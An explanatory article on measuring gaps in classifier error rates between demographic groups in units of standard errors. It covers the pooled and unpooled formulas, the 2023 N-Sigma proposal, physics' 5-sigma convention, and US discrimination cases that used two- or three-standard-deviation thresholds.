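# Expressing Gaps in Classifier Error Rates Between Demographic Groups as Numbers of Standard Errors

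## How a gap between two error rates becomes a number of standard errors

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It may be used to decide whether two photographs show the same person, or whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. Its error rate is the share of cases of a given kind that it gets wrong, and this rate often differs between demographic groups. To measure the difference, auditors subtract a reference rate from a group's error rate and call the result, in percentage points, the gap. The reference rate can be another group's rate, the whole population's rate or a fixed benchmark.

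Even a classifier that is equally accurate for every group will nearly always show some gap between their error rates in a test, just as two people who each toss a fair coin a thousand times will seldom get the same number of heads. The N-sigma score allows for this by dividing the gap by its standard error, which measures how far the gap would typically stray by chance if someone repeated the test on fresh cases. Sigma is the Greek letter statisticians use for a standard deviation, and a "3-sigma" gap is three times its standard error. Textbooks call this quantity the two-proportion z-statistic, and auditors still use that name. For example, *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports a z-statistic for each subgroup gap in the error rates of software that handles advance approval of medical treatment.

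The calculation needs only four counts, the number of errors and the number of cases in each group. Suppose a classifier makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases from one group and 200 errors in 4,000 cases from the reference group. The error rates are 8% and 5%, so the gap is 3 percentage points. That gap is about 3.2, 3.7 or 4.4 standard errors, depending on what the auditor wants to know.

### What the 8% estimates

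The denominator of an error rate includes only the kind of case the rate is defined on. A false positive rate, for example, is the share of errors among actual negatives, such as defendants who were never arrested again. If a test covers 2,500 people from the group and 1,000 of them are actual negatives, the sample size for the false positive rate is 1,000.

An observed error rate estimates a true rate that the auditor cannot observe directly. In *Evaluating Hypotheses*, lecture slides for a machine-learning textbook, Mitchell (1997) distinguishes a classifier's sample error, the share of a particular test set that it misclassifies, from its true error, the probability that it will misclassify a case drawn at random from the whole distribution. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) similarly treats the questions in a language model test as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population"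 of questions.

A person who cares only about the test set doesn't need standard errors, because the classifier got exactly 8% of those 1,000 cases wrong and there is no chance variation to allow for. AI 800-3, a report by the US standards institute NIST, as summarised by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across a broader population of similar questions. An N-sigma score concerns the broader population. If the auditor used whatever cases were at hand instead of drawing them at random, calculating the score means treating them as a random sample, and the score is reliable only to the extent that they resemble one.

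### The standard error of one rate

Give each case a 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and a 0 if it gets it right, and write $p$ for the true error. The average case then has the value $p$. With probability $p$ a case lies $1-p$ above that average, and with probability $1-p$ it lies $p$ below. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, comes to

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

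Variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of errors in $n$ independent cases has variance $np(1-p)$. The error rate is that number divided by $n$. Dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$, and the square root of this is the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The true $p$ is unknown, so the auditor uses the observed rate. The standard error for the group is then $\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92/1000}$, or 0.86 percentage points. For the reference group, which has four times as many cases and a lower error rate, it is 0.34 points.

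The standard error is the standard deviation that the error rate would show over repeated samples. People often confuse it with the standard deviation of the individual values. Among the group's thousand ones and zeros, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92} = 0.27$, or 27 points, and it would stay near 27 points in a test of a million cases. The standard error is 27 points divided by the square root of 1,000, the number of cases, so it shrinks as the test gets larger.

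*Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter written for American judges, illustrates the difference between a standard deviation and a standard error with the papers of President Nixon, who sued for compensation after the government impounded them. In this simplified account, Nixon's appraisers valued a random sample of 500 boxes out of 20,000. The boxes averaged 2,000 dollars, with a standard deviation of 2,200 dollars because a few were worth far more than the rest. The standard error of the average was only about 100 dollars. Kaye and Stern add that courts usually say "standard deviation" when they mean the standard error, and "sigma" is used just as loosely.

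### Three versions of the score

Two separate samples each bring their own chance variation to the gap. Their variances add even though the auditor subtracts one rate from the other, because luck can push the group's rate up while it pushes the reference rate down. The standard error of the gap is therefore

$$SE_{\text{unpooled}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}, \qquad SE_i^2 = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i},$$

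where $i$ is 1 for the group and 2 for the reference group. LibreTexts' *Difference of two proportions* builds it in the same way from the two separate standard errors. In the example it is 0.92 points, and 3 divided by 0.92 is 3.2.

The unpooled standard error uses each group's own error rate, and it suits an auditor who wants to know how precise the measured gap is. For a gap of 3 percentage points, going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives an interval from 1.2 to 4.8 points. Intervals computed this way contain the true gap about 95% of the time.

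A significance test starts elsewhere. The auditor supposes, for the sake of argument, that the two true rates are equal, and asks how unusual the observed gap would then be. If the rates are equal, 8% and 5% are two estimates of a single number, and all the data together give a better one. Emory University's *Hypothesis Tests for Proportions (Two Samples)* derives the pooled form by exactly this substitution. The pooled rate $\bar p$ is 280 errors in 5,000 cases, or 5.6%, and the standard error becomes

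$$SE_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)},$$

which is 0.81 points. The score rises to 3.7. Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas*, a page from a statistics course, prescribes the pooled form for tests and the unpooled form for intervals, and warns that many statistical programs use the unpooled form unless the user changes a setting. Two auditors with identical counts can thus report 3.2 and 3.7 without either having made a slip.

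Sometimes the reference is a fixed number, such as a 5% ceiling in a purchasing contract, so only the group's measured error rate varies by chance. If the group's true error rate were exactly 5%, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/1000}$, or 0.69 percentage points, and the observed gap would be 4.4 standard errors.

| Version | Question | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
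| Unpooled | How precise is the measured gap? | 0.92 points | 3.2 |
| Pooled | How unusual is this gap if both groups share one true rate? | 0.81 points | 3.7 |
| Fixed benchmark | How unusual is 8% if the group's true rate is exactly 5%? | 0.69 points | 4.4 |

The three scores differ mostly because of the smaller sample. The group's 1,000 cases contribute 86% of the unpooled variance, so the score depends heavily on the rate used for them, which is 8% in the unpooled version, 5.6% in the pooled one, and 5% against the benchmark. The pooled score is not always larger than the unpooled one. If the small group had the 5% rate and the large group the 8%, the pooled score would be 3.2 in absolute value and the unpooled score 3.7. The benchmark score of 4.4 is valid only if the benchmark is fixed. An auditor who measured the 5% on 4,000 cases but treats it as exact ignores a standard error of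 0.34 points and overstates the evidence.

### When the reference contains the group

Auditors often compare a group's error rate with the rate for the whole population, including the group itself. In the example, the whole population has 280 errors in 5,000 cases, or 5.6%, and the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.4. It shrinks because the group is a fifth of the population, so its own errors count towards the overall rate. In general, if a group is a share $f$ of the population, its gap to the whole is $1-f$ times its gap to the rest.

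The two rates are no longer independent, because the group's 80 errors count in both. Someone who overlooks this and puts 8% of 1,000 and 5.6% of 5,000 into the unpooled formula gets a score of 2.6, which is too low. When two estimates tend to rise and fall together, the variance of their difference is smaller than the sum of their variances. Miller makes that correction for two language models that answer the same questions, by subtracting twice the covariance, a measure of how far the two move together. The same correction here shrinks the standard error by the factor $1-f$ as well. The factor cancels, and the score returns to 3.2 unpooled or 3.7 pooled. Written out, the pooled standard error for a group inside a population of $N$ cases is

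$$\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}-\frac{1}{N}\right)},$$

with a minus sign where the formula for separate groups has a plus.

If the auditor uses the right formula, comparing a group with the whole population instead of with everyone else changes the reported size of the gap but not the strength of the evidence. For example, if a group makes up 90% of the population, its gap to the whole population is one tenth of its gap to everyone else.

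### From a score to a probability

If the true rates are equal and the samples are large, the score behaves like a random draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each score corresponds to a probability. Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference work for physicists, gives the share of the distribution within 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations of the mean as 68.27%, 95.45% and 99.73%. The remaining share is the two-sided probability, the chance of a score at least that far from zero in either direction.

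| Score (either sign) | Two-sided probability if the true rates are equal | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 1 in 22 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1 in 370 |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 1 in 1.7 million |

Two-sided figures suit most audits because a group can do better or worse than the reference. Physicists looking for a new particle care only about an excess, so they count one side of the curve. Their 5 sigma threshold for a discovery therefore corresponds to about 1 in 3.5 million, half the figure in the table. Scientific American's *5 Sigma What's That?* reports that some news outlets gave the two-sided number for the Higgs boson when the one-sided number applied.

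A modest difference in the standard error makes a large difference in the probability, because probabilities fall steeply in the tail of the normal curve. The example's three scores correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 850, 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 74,000. A quoted probability is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version of the formula was used.

The figure "1 in 4,500" is the chance of getting data this extreme if the two error rates are equal. It is even more tempting to misread it as the chance that the classifier is fair. Kaye and Stern collect examples of judges, including the Supreme Court, making this kind of mistake. The calculation assumes that the rates are equal, so it cannot also give the probability that they are. Finding that probability would require knowing how common equal rates are to begin with.

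An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 comparisons between groups have equal true error rates and 100 have unequal ones, and that the tests have 50% power, meaning that half of the unequal pairs score beyond 2. About 41 of the equal pairs will score beyond 2 by chance, along with 50 of the unequal pairs. So 41 of the 91 flagged comparisons, or 45%, involve equal rates, even though each equal pair had less than a 5% chance of being flagged. With 500 pairs of each kind and the same cutoff and power, the figure drops to 8%.

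Fairness also differs from equal error rates. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, imagine a bank that lends to every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying, whatever the applicant's group. Among the people who get loans, 71% of one group repay and 64% of the other, because the two groups' chances of repaying are spread differently above the 50% cutoff. If each unpaid loan counts as an error, the error rates are 29% and 36%. The 7-point gap is real, and with enough loans its score would pass any threshold, yet the bank applied the same standard to everybody. A high score is good evidence that two rates differ, but explaining the difference and judging whether it is unjust require information about the classifier and its use beyond the four counts.

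### Why more data raises the score

The pooled score splits into two factors:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}} \times \sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}}.$$

The fraction on the left depends only on the error rates and, through the pooled rate, the relative sizes of the groups, while the square root on the right depends only on how many cases the auditor tested. If both samples become ten times larger and the rates stay the same, the score is multiplied by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

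| Group | Reference group | Gap | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors in 100 | 20 errors in 400 | 3 points | 1.2 |
| 80 errors in 1,000 | 200 errors in 4,000 | 3 points | 3.7 |
| 800 errors in 10,000 | 2,000 errors in 40,000 | 3 points | 11.7 |

A person from the group faces the same 8% risk of an error in every row, but someone who saw only the scores might suppose that the last classifier was ten times as biased as the first. Kaye and Stern give the example of a company that hires 52% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants. That difference is 1.3 standard errors with 1,000 applicants of each sex, and 13.4 with 100,000 of each. One of the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), is that statistical significance does not measure the size of an effect or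 its importance.

A small test can also give a low score when the gap is real. Suppose the true error rates are 8% and 5%, and an auditor has only 100 cases from the first group and 400 from the second. By the normal approximation, the score will exceed 2 only about a quarter of the time. A low score from so small a test is therefore no basis for saying that the classifier treats the groups alike.

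Adding cases to only one group does little to raise the score. If the group stays at 1,000 cases and the reference group grows without limit, the pooled score rises from 3.7 towards a limit of 4.4, while the unpooled score has a limit of 3.5. In most audits the minority group has the fewest cases, so its size limits how high the score can go.

### Assumptions

All of these calculations depend on four conditions, which an auditor has to check separately because the score doesn't show whether they hold.

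- The cases are independent, both within each group and between the groups. When Miller allowed for test questions that came in related clusters, the standard error on one reading test tripled. Face verification raises the same difficulty when one person's photographs appear in many comparisons.
- Each group has enough errors for the normal curve to be a fair approximation. Penn State asks for at least 10 cases of each outcome in each group, here 10 errors and 10 correct decisions, which already rules out the 8 errors in the smallest test above.
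- The auditor chose the comparison before seeing the results. Anyone who looks through many groups and reports the largest gap will find high scores by luck alone. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect.
- The labels that define an error are correct, and so are the records of who belongs to which group.

A failure of the last condition is the hardest to notice, because a standard error measures only random error. Suppose the classifier's true error rate is 5% for everyone, but the people who prepared the test mislabelled one in thirty of the group's cases, regardless of how the classifier had decided them. On those cases, the classifier's correct decisions now count as errors and its few wrong ones count as correct, so the group's apparent error rate rises to 8%. The labelling mistakes account for the whole 3-point gap, yet in the test with 10,000 and 40,000 cases the gap would still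 equal 11.7 standard errors.

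## The N-Sigma method of 2023

DeAlcala, Serna and colleagues (2023) proposed N-Sigma in *Measuring Bias in AI Models* as a way for regulators and companies to measure bias. They presented the paper, which includes experiments on face recognition, at COMPSAC, a computing conference. It had circulated that April as *Measuring Bias in AI Models with Application to Face Biometrics*.

The European Commission's proposed AI rules motivated DeAlcala and colleagues. The rules place heavier duties on riskier uses, so companies would need ways to assess risks, including the risk of bias. They offered N-Sigma as a basis for such assessments, described it as a popular way to validate hypotheses in physics and the social sciences, and wrote that its application to machine learning was "yet unexplored".

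Expressing gaps as a number of sigmas is attractive because it puts differences in very different error rates on one scale, but only if everyone divides by the same quantity. The paper's abstract does not give a formula or scores for individual groups. It states that the paper discusses advantages and drawbacks "with respect to other popular statistical tests", but does not name the tests.

### Which standard deviation?

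Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, describe N-Sigma in one sentence, as a difference of accuracy rates "normalized by the empirical standard deviation". "Empirical" means calculated from data. The description fits at least three denominators, and only the formula in the 2023 paper itself can decide between them:

- the standard deviation of individual outcomes (the ones and zeros)
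- the standard error of the gap
- the standard deviation of the groups' error rates around their mean.

The standard deviation between groups works badly as a denominator because an outlying group inflates it along with its own distance from the mean. Suppose three groups have an error rate of 5% and a fourth has 6%. The mean is 5.25% and the standard deviation is 0.5 points, so the fourth group lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If its error rate were 50% instead, the mean would be 16.25%, the standard deviation would be 22.5 points, and the score would again be 1.5. No set of four error rates can produce a higher score. A score of 3 requires at least 11 groups, and a score of 5 requires at least 27. Researchers do use the spread between groups as a measure of bias in itself. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues mention a study that used the variance of a model's precision across demographic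 groups.

DeAlcala and colleagues most likely mean the standard error when they write "standard deviation." They compare their method with statistical tests, which need a standard error, and physicists who report a result in sigmas mean the uncertainty of the measurement. Calling the standard error a "standard deviation" would be a common loose usage, also found in American courts.

Morales and Fierrez, two of the five researchers, have also used "N-sigma" in another sense. In *Balancing Tails when Comparing Distributions* (Solano, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025), they and their coauthors studied the similarity scores that a face recognition system gives to pairs of photographs. Most errors come from the tails of the score distributions, such as the unusually high scores among pairs of different people. Their "N-sigma rule" places the boundary of a tail N standard deviations from the mean.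 Sigma in this rule is the standard deviation of individual similarity scores, and they fix N at 3 in advance, whereas in the N-Sigma method N is the result.

### Why the choice matters

The two main candidates behave differently in a hypothetical test. An auditor keeps adding cases, always in equal numbers from a group and a reference group, whose true error rates are 8% and 5%.

| Cases per group | Errors (group, reference) | Gap | Gap ÷ standard deviation | Gap ÷ standard error |
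|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11, 5 | 6.0 points | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 84, 52 | 3.2 points | 0.13 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 805, 498 | 3.1 points | 0.12 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 7,990, 5,015 | 3.0 points | 0.12 | 27.0 |

The standard deviation here is that of the individual outcomes in both groups combined, $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$, which stays near 25 points however many cases the auditor adds. Dividing the gap by it gives an effect size, which measures how large the difference is. The effect size is unreliable in the first row because the observed gap is unreliable, and it settles near 0.12 as the error rates settle. With $n$ cases in each group, the pooled score in the last column is the effect size times $\sqrt{n/2}$, so it keeps growing with $n$ if the true rates differ at all.

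Research on language models uses both denominators. *Bioalignment* (2026), a study of the models' disposition toward biological systems, reports Cohen's d, an effect size that divides a difference in means by a pooled standard deviation. It treats values from 0.2 to 0.5 as small, from 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and above 0.8 as large. The gap in the table falls below the range for small, although the group has 60% more errors than the reference group. These labels are a poor guide when errors are rare. Error rates of 2% and 1% give an effect size of only 0.08, although the first group's risk is twice the second's.

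*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which concerns cognitive biases in language models, divides by a standard error instead. For two sets of 1,000 values with an assumed standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.045, so the researchers classify any bias score between −0.088 and 0.088 as neutral. If they had collected 4,000 values in each set, the limits would have been −0.044 and 0.044, and a model with a bias score of 0.06 would have moved from neutral to biased without any change in its answers.

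Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, whose own measure starts from the sample size needed to detect a gap, think a bias measure is better if it separates the bias from the uncertainty in measuring it. A score based on the standard error combines the two. It is useful for judging whether a gap exists, but it cannot rank classifiers by bias unless their test samples were the same size and similarly divided between the groups. Even then, the ranking can differ from one based on the gap in percentage points if the classifiers have different overall error rates.

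If regulators adopted such a score with a fixed limit, a company could pass more easily by testing fewer people. An effect size removes that incentive, but it does not show how much data is behind it. For example, the 0.22 in the first row of the table looks like the worst of the four results, but it is based on 16 errors.

### Was the approach new?

The claim that nobody had explored the method in machine learning is true, at most, of its name. The statistic is the ordinary comparison of two proportions. American courts have used a closely related statistic in discrimination cases since 1977, and Mitchell's slides already treated a classifier's measured error as an estimate of its true error in 1997.

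Face recognition had its own precedent. *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of FNMRs* (2023) deals with false non-match rates, the share of same-person pairs that a system fails to recognise. It credits a 2010 work with "a definitive methodology" for testing whether biometric error rates are equal. That methodology addressed the same question as an N-sigma score, but it used resampling, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data to see how much the results vary.

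Other researchers had estimated the uncertainty in measurements of bias without expressing gaps as numbers of standard errors. *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition* (2022) draws bands around the error curves of women and men to show the range in which each curve probably lies. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) examines single-number summaries of how much a model's performance varies across groups, using 1,000 simulations for each of several settings to estimate how far these summaries differ, on average, from the true disparity. For example, if four groups all have a true error rate of 5% and an auditor tests 1,000 people from each, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 1.4 percentage points on average through chance alone, which the auditor could mistake for bias.

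A Stanford AI Lab post discusses whether 500 examples are enough to call a program biased with 95% confidence. In its hypothetical example, the program matches pronouns to nouns and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, such as those with a female nurse, than on sentences that don't. If half the examples fit the stereotype and the program is wrong about half the time, the variance is at its maximum and the gap is 1.1 standard errors. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the same gap would be 2.1 standard errors. The post is undated, so it is not evidence of who came first.

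The claim by DeAlcala and colleagues is better supported if they meant that few people applied such tests in practice. *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of FNMRs* lists nine evaluations of face recognition across demographic groups that presented no statistical method for judging fairness.

That habit persisted after 2023, even among researchers who had worked on N-Sigma. When Solano and colleagues compared bias measures for face recognition in 2025, none of the measures divided a gap by its standard error. One of them, which NIST also uses, divides the highest false match rate of any group by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. (A false match occurs when the system accepts two different people as the same person.) For one system tested on MORPH, a collection of face photographs, this ratio was 2.9. Solano and colleagues warn that at very low error rates such differences may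 rest on a few samples, but the ratio doesn't show how many. DeAlcala has moved to another subject. His publications since 2024, as listed by the Spanish university library consortium Consorcio Madroño, all concern ways to detect whether particular data was used to train a model.

### Should audits adopt 5 sigma?

The abstract uses a unit from physics but sets no threshold for bias. The 5 sigma convention for discoveries in particle physics grew out of false alarms in the 1960s. Experiments then produced thousands of histograms a year, and physicists searched each one for a bump that might be a new particle. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld argued that such a large search would turn up many impressive bumps by chance alone, and advised theorists to wait for effects of nearly 5 sigma.

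The high threshold also leaves a margin for errors that the standard error omits, but that margin is not always enough. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a 6-sigma result caused mainly by a badly connected optical fibre.

The argument that many searches call for a high threshold applies less strongly to audits, because an audit makes far fewer comparisons. An auditor who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm can divide that 5% by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction). The threshold is then 2.8 sigma for 10 comparisons, 3.5 for 100 and 4.1 for 1,000. A threshold of 5 sigma would suit about 87,000 comparisons.

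Such a high threshold would also miss many real gaps. Suppose a test includes 1,000 people from a group with a true error rate of 8% and 4,000 from a reference group with a true rate of 5%. By the normal approximation, the pooled score will exceed 2 about 93% of the time but exceed 5 only about 12% of the time. Physicists can often wait for more data before they announce a particle, but a classifier may go on making decisions about people while an auditor waits. Physicists also have reason to doubt any apparent signal, since most searches find no new particle. Unequal error rates are common enough that a 3-sigma gap is much less surprising than a 3-sigma signal in physics.

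Errors that the calculation leaves out are at least as serious in audits as in physics. Solano and colleagues cite research showing that poor image quality often accounts for the bias that face recognition tests measure. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 5% for everyone on photographs of equal quality, but the test contains worse photographs of one group, which raise that group's rate to 6%. The expected score passes 5 once the test has about 26,000 cases per group. A 5-sigma threshold raises the number of cases needed to trigger this false alarm but doesn't prevent it, so the auditor has to compare the quality of the photographs or repeat the test with a different set.

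## The US courts' rule of two or three standard deviations

American courts have expressed gaps between groups in standard deviations since 1977, with a threshold of two or three instead of the five used in physics. They compare selection rates, such as the share of candidates an employer promotes, rather than error rates, so they don't need to establish whether each decision was correct. The same arithmetic applies to both kinds of rate because each measures how often one of two outcomes occurs.

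### *Castaneda*: 339 grand jurors instead of 688

In 1972 a grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican-American, for burglary with intent to rape. After his conviction he argued that the county kept Mexican-Americans off its grand juries. A judge appointed a few commissioners, who chose the people to summon for grand jury service. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population in the 1970 census, but 39% of the people summoned from 1962 to 1972 (339 of 870).

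In a footnote to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court calculated how surprising this would be if the commissioners had drawn names at random from the population:

1. The expected number of Mexican-Americans is $870 \times 0.791 = 688$.
2. The standard deviation of that number is $\sqrt{870 \times 0.791 \times 0.209}$, or about 12.
3. The observed number, 339, is 349 below the expected one, and 349 divided by 12 is about 29.

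The Court added a general rule for large samples. If the difference is "greater than two or three standard deviations", a social scientist would doubt that the drawing was random.

This calculation compares a count with a fixed benchmark, the census figure of 79.1%. Dividing both the shortfall and its standard deviation by 870 gives a gap of 40 percentage points and a standard error of 1.4 points, so the gap is still 29 standard errors.

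The benchmark was open to dispute because not everyone in the county could serve on a jury. The Court considered two lower figures for the Mexican-American share: 76.1% when foreign-born residents are left out, and 65% among people aged 25 and over with some schooling. Even with the 65% figure, the shortfall is 16 standard deviations.

A score that high rules out chance, but nobody had supposed that the commissioners chose people at random. A lower court suggested that the commissioners came from the wealthier classes and had picked people of their own class. The score cannot distinguish that explanation from ethnic discrimination. Partida won by five votes to four because his statistics and the subjective selection procedure together made a prima facie case, meaning evidence strong enough that the other side must answer it. Texas never called the commissioners to explain their choices.

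### *Hazelwood*: one count, several benchmarks

The benchmark mattered much more in the Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Hazelwood, a suburban district near St. Louis, hired 405 teachers over two school years, 15 of them Black. The federal government wanted to compare the Black share of these hires with the Black share of all teachers in St. Louis County and the city combined. The district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black.

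| Benchmark | Expected Black hires | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (county without the city) | 23 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 10% (some other districts in the county) | 41 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 15.4% (county and city) | 62 | 7.3 | 6.5 |

The Court thought that the right benchmark might lie between 5.7% and 15.4%. The shortfall passes two standard deviations at a benchmark of about 6.1% and three at about 7.7%, so nearly any benchmark in the Court's range would have counted against the district. The Court sent the case back for a trial judge to decide which teachers belonged in the comparison. It also wrote that it did not mean to require precise calculations of significance.

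The shortfall of Black teachers was larger across Hazelwood's whole teaching staff than among its recent hires. In 1973–74 only 22 of its 1,231 teachers were Black, which was more than five standard deviations below the number expected even under the 5.7% benchmark. But many of the 1,231 had joined before March 1972, when the federal ban on employment discrimination first covered public employers. The shortfall across the whole staff was therefore weak evidence about the hiring decisions that the law covered.

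Justice Stevens, who dissented, reported a law clerk's calculation that random selection would produce a disparity this large only about 5% of the time, even with the 5.7% benchmark. That result sounds significant, but it is compatible with the majority's figure of less than two standard deviations if the clerk counted only shortfalls. The normal curve gives 4% for a shortfall of this size and 8% for an equal difference in either direction.

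### *Waisome*: two groups and the four-fifths rule

In *Waisome v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, compared two groups' promotion rates without an outside benchmark, as an auditor does when comparing two groups in the same test. The Port Authority had promoted 70 of 501 white candidates (14.0%) and 5 of 63 Black candidates (7.9%) to police sergeant.

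The gap is 6.0 percentage points. The pooled promotion rate is 75 in 564, or 13.3%, which gives a standard error of 4.5 points, so the gap is 1.33 standard errors. The court reported 1.34, which is the result with 499 white candidates, a total given elsewhere in its ruling. The unpooled formula gives 1.6. Under the courts' rule, chance could easily explain the gap.

The same figures also fail the "four-fifths rule" in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Black candidates' promotion rate was about 57% of the white candidates' rate.

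The two tests give different results because the ratio doesn't account for the number of candidates. With only 63 Black candidates, each promotion changes the ratio by about 11 percentage points. If the true rates had been equal, the Black candidates' rate would have fallen below four-fifths of the white rate by chance about a quarter of the time. The score accounts for this chance variation, but it fails to detect many real gaps in groups of this size. If the true rates had been 14% and 8%, the score would have exceeded 2 only about a fifth of the time.

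When groups are large, a gap can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still exceed 1.96 standard errors. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit described a hypothetical employer that promotes 9.1% of its Black employees and 9.9% of its white employees. The ratio of these rates is 92%, well above four-fifths, regardless of the number of employees. The gap is 0.6 standard errors with 1,000 employees in each group, and it passes 1.96 when each group has about 10,300.

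The trial judge in *Waisome* took the score of 1.34 as proof that the promotions had no disparate impact. The Second Circuit reversed the ruling, reasoning that a low score based on so few promotions is weak evidence either way, and looked for evidence based on more data. Officers needed at least 76 on a written test to have a realistic chance of promotion. About 72% of white candidates scored that high, but only 42% of Black candidates did, a gap of 4.77 standard deviations. This was better evidence than the promotions because far more candidates scored at least 76 than became sergeants.

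### Scores near 2

The courts have never set an exact threshold. The First Circuit pointed out in *Jones* that "greater than two or three" is an odd phrase, since any number greater than three is also greater than two. Most federal courts now use 1.96 standard deviations, which corresponds to a 5% probability of a gap at least that large, in either direction, if the groups have equal chances.

In *Paige v. California* (2007), the Ninth Circuit considered a disparity of 2.18 standard deviations for minority officers across several years of California Highway Patrol promotion tests. The trial judge had dismissed the disparity as too small. The appeals court called that a clear error, because experts for both sides accepted a threshold of 1.96 and nothing in the case justified a higher one. It added that a case about intentional discrimination would need a larger disparity. The officers still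 lost, because their expert had relied on records that miscoded some applicants' race and the trial judge was entitled to give his analysis little weight.

In *Waisome*, 455 of 508 white candidates and 50 of 64 Black candidates passed the written test as a whole, a gap of 2.68 standard deviations. The Second Circuit agreed with the trial judge that this was not a substantial disparity. The Black candidates' pass rate was 87% of the white candidates' rate, and the judge had reasoned that the result would not have been significant if two more Black candidates had passed. By the pooled formula, two more passes would have reduced the gap to 1.98 standard deviations. That is below 2 but above 1.96, so the judge's argument works only if the threshold is rounded to 2.

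Moving a few people from one outcome to the other is a reasonable way to see how much a result depends on them, but it adds little information beyond the number of standard errors. A gap of 2.68 standard errors in a group of 64 is always only a few people away from the threshold.

### Does a gap also have to be large?

Lawyers disagree about whether employees must show that a disparity is "practically significant," meaning large enough to matter, as well as statistically significant. The question arises in disparate impact cases, in which a practice that treats everyone alike on paper falls more heavily on one group. Employees in these cases need not prove that the employer meant to discriminate. If they make a prima facie case, the employer can still win by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.

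In *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp* (2010), the Third Circuit considered Amtrak's rule that union employees had to spend a year in their current post before applying for management jobs. An expert for the women who sued found that the rule blocked women more often than men. The gap was 3.855 standard deviations after a correction for people who appeared in several pools of candidates, but women's eligibility rate was 96.8% of men's. The court held that employees did not have to show practical significance and reversed a judgment for Amtrak.

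The score in *Stagi* depended on how the expert grouped the data. He combined 716 pools, each made up of the employees who might have competed for one vacancy. Amtrak's expert kept about 600 pools separate and compared women with men inside each. Across all of them, he found only about six more blocked women than expected, which was not significant. The Third Circuit didn't decide which analysis was better, leaving that for further proceedings.

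*Jones* is the closest of these cases to an audit of a classifier. The Boston police tested officers' hair for drugs every year. From 1999 to 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests of Black officers and cadets (1.3%) were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,835 tests of white ones (0.3%). The plaintiffs, who denied using cocaine, argued that the test produced false positives with hair types common among Black people. But nobody knew how many of the positive results were wrong, so different rates of drug use, different rates of error or both could have produced the gap.

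The First Circuit reported a score of 7.14, while the pooled formula gives 7.5. The scores differ because the department's experts seem to have used exact probabilities instead of the normal approximation. In 2005, for example, there were three positive results in 529 tests of Black officers and one in 1,289 tests of white officers. The pooled formula gives a score of 2.0, just over the legal threshold, but the ruling lists 1.43, which matches the exact one-sided probability. The exact calculation is more reliable here because there were only four positive results.

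The department also objected that the results were not independent because it had tested many of the same people year after year. The First Circuit declined to consider this because the department had not developed the argument in the trial court. The objection was relevant, since the formula assumes independent cases.

The department's main defence was the four-fifths rule. The district court ruled for the department without a trial, relying on the fact that Black officers passed the test at no less than 97% of the white rate (Califano and Kappelman, 2012). The appeals court disagreed and held that the officers had made their prima facie case.

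| Practice | Ratio of selection rates | Score | Below four-fifths? | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Waisome*, promotions | 57% | 1.34 | Yes | No |
| *Waisome*, written test | 87% | 2.68 | No | Yes |
| *Stagi*, one-year rule | 97% | 3.86 | No | Yes |
| *Jones*, hair tests | 99% | 7.14 | No | Yes |

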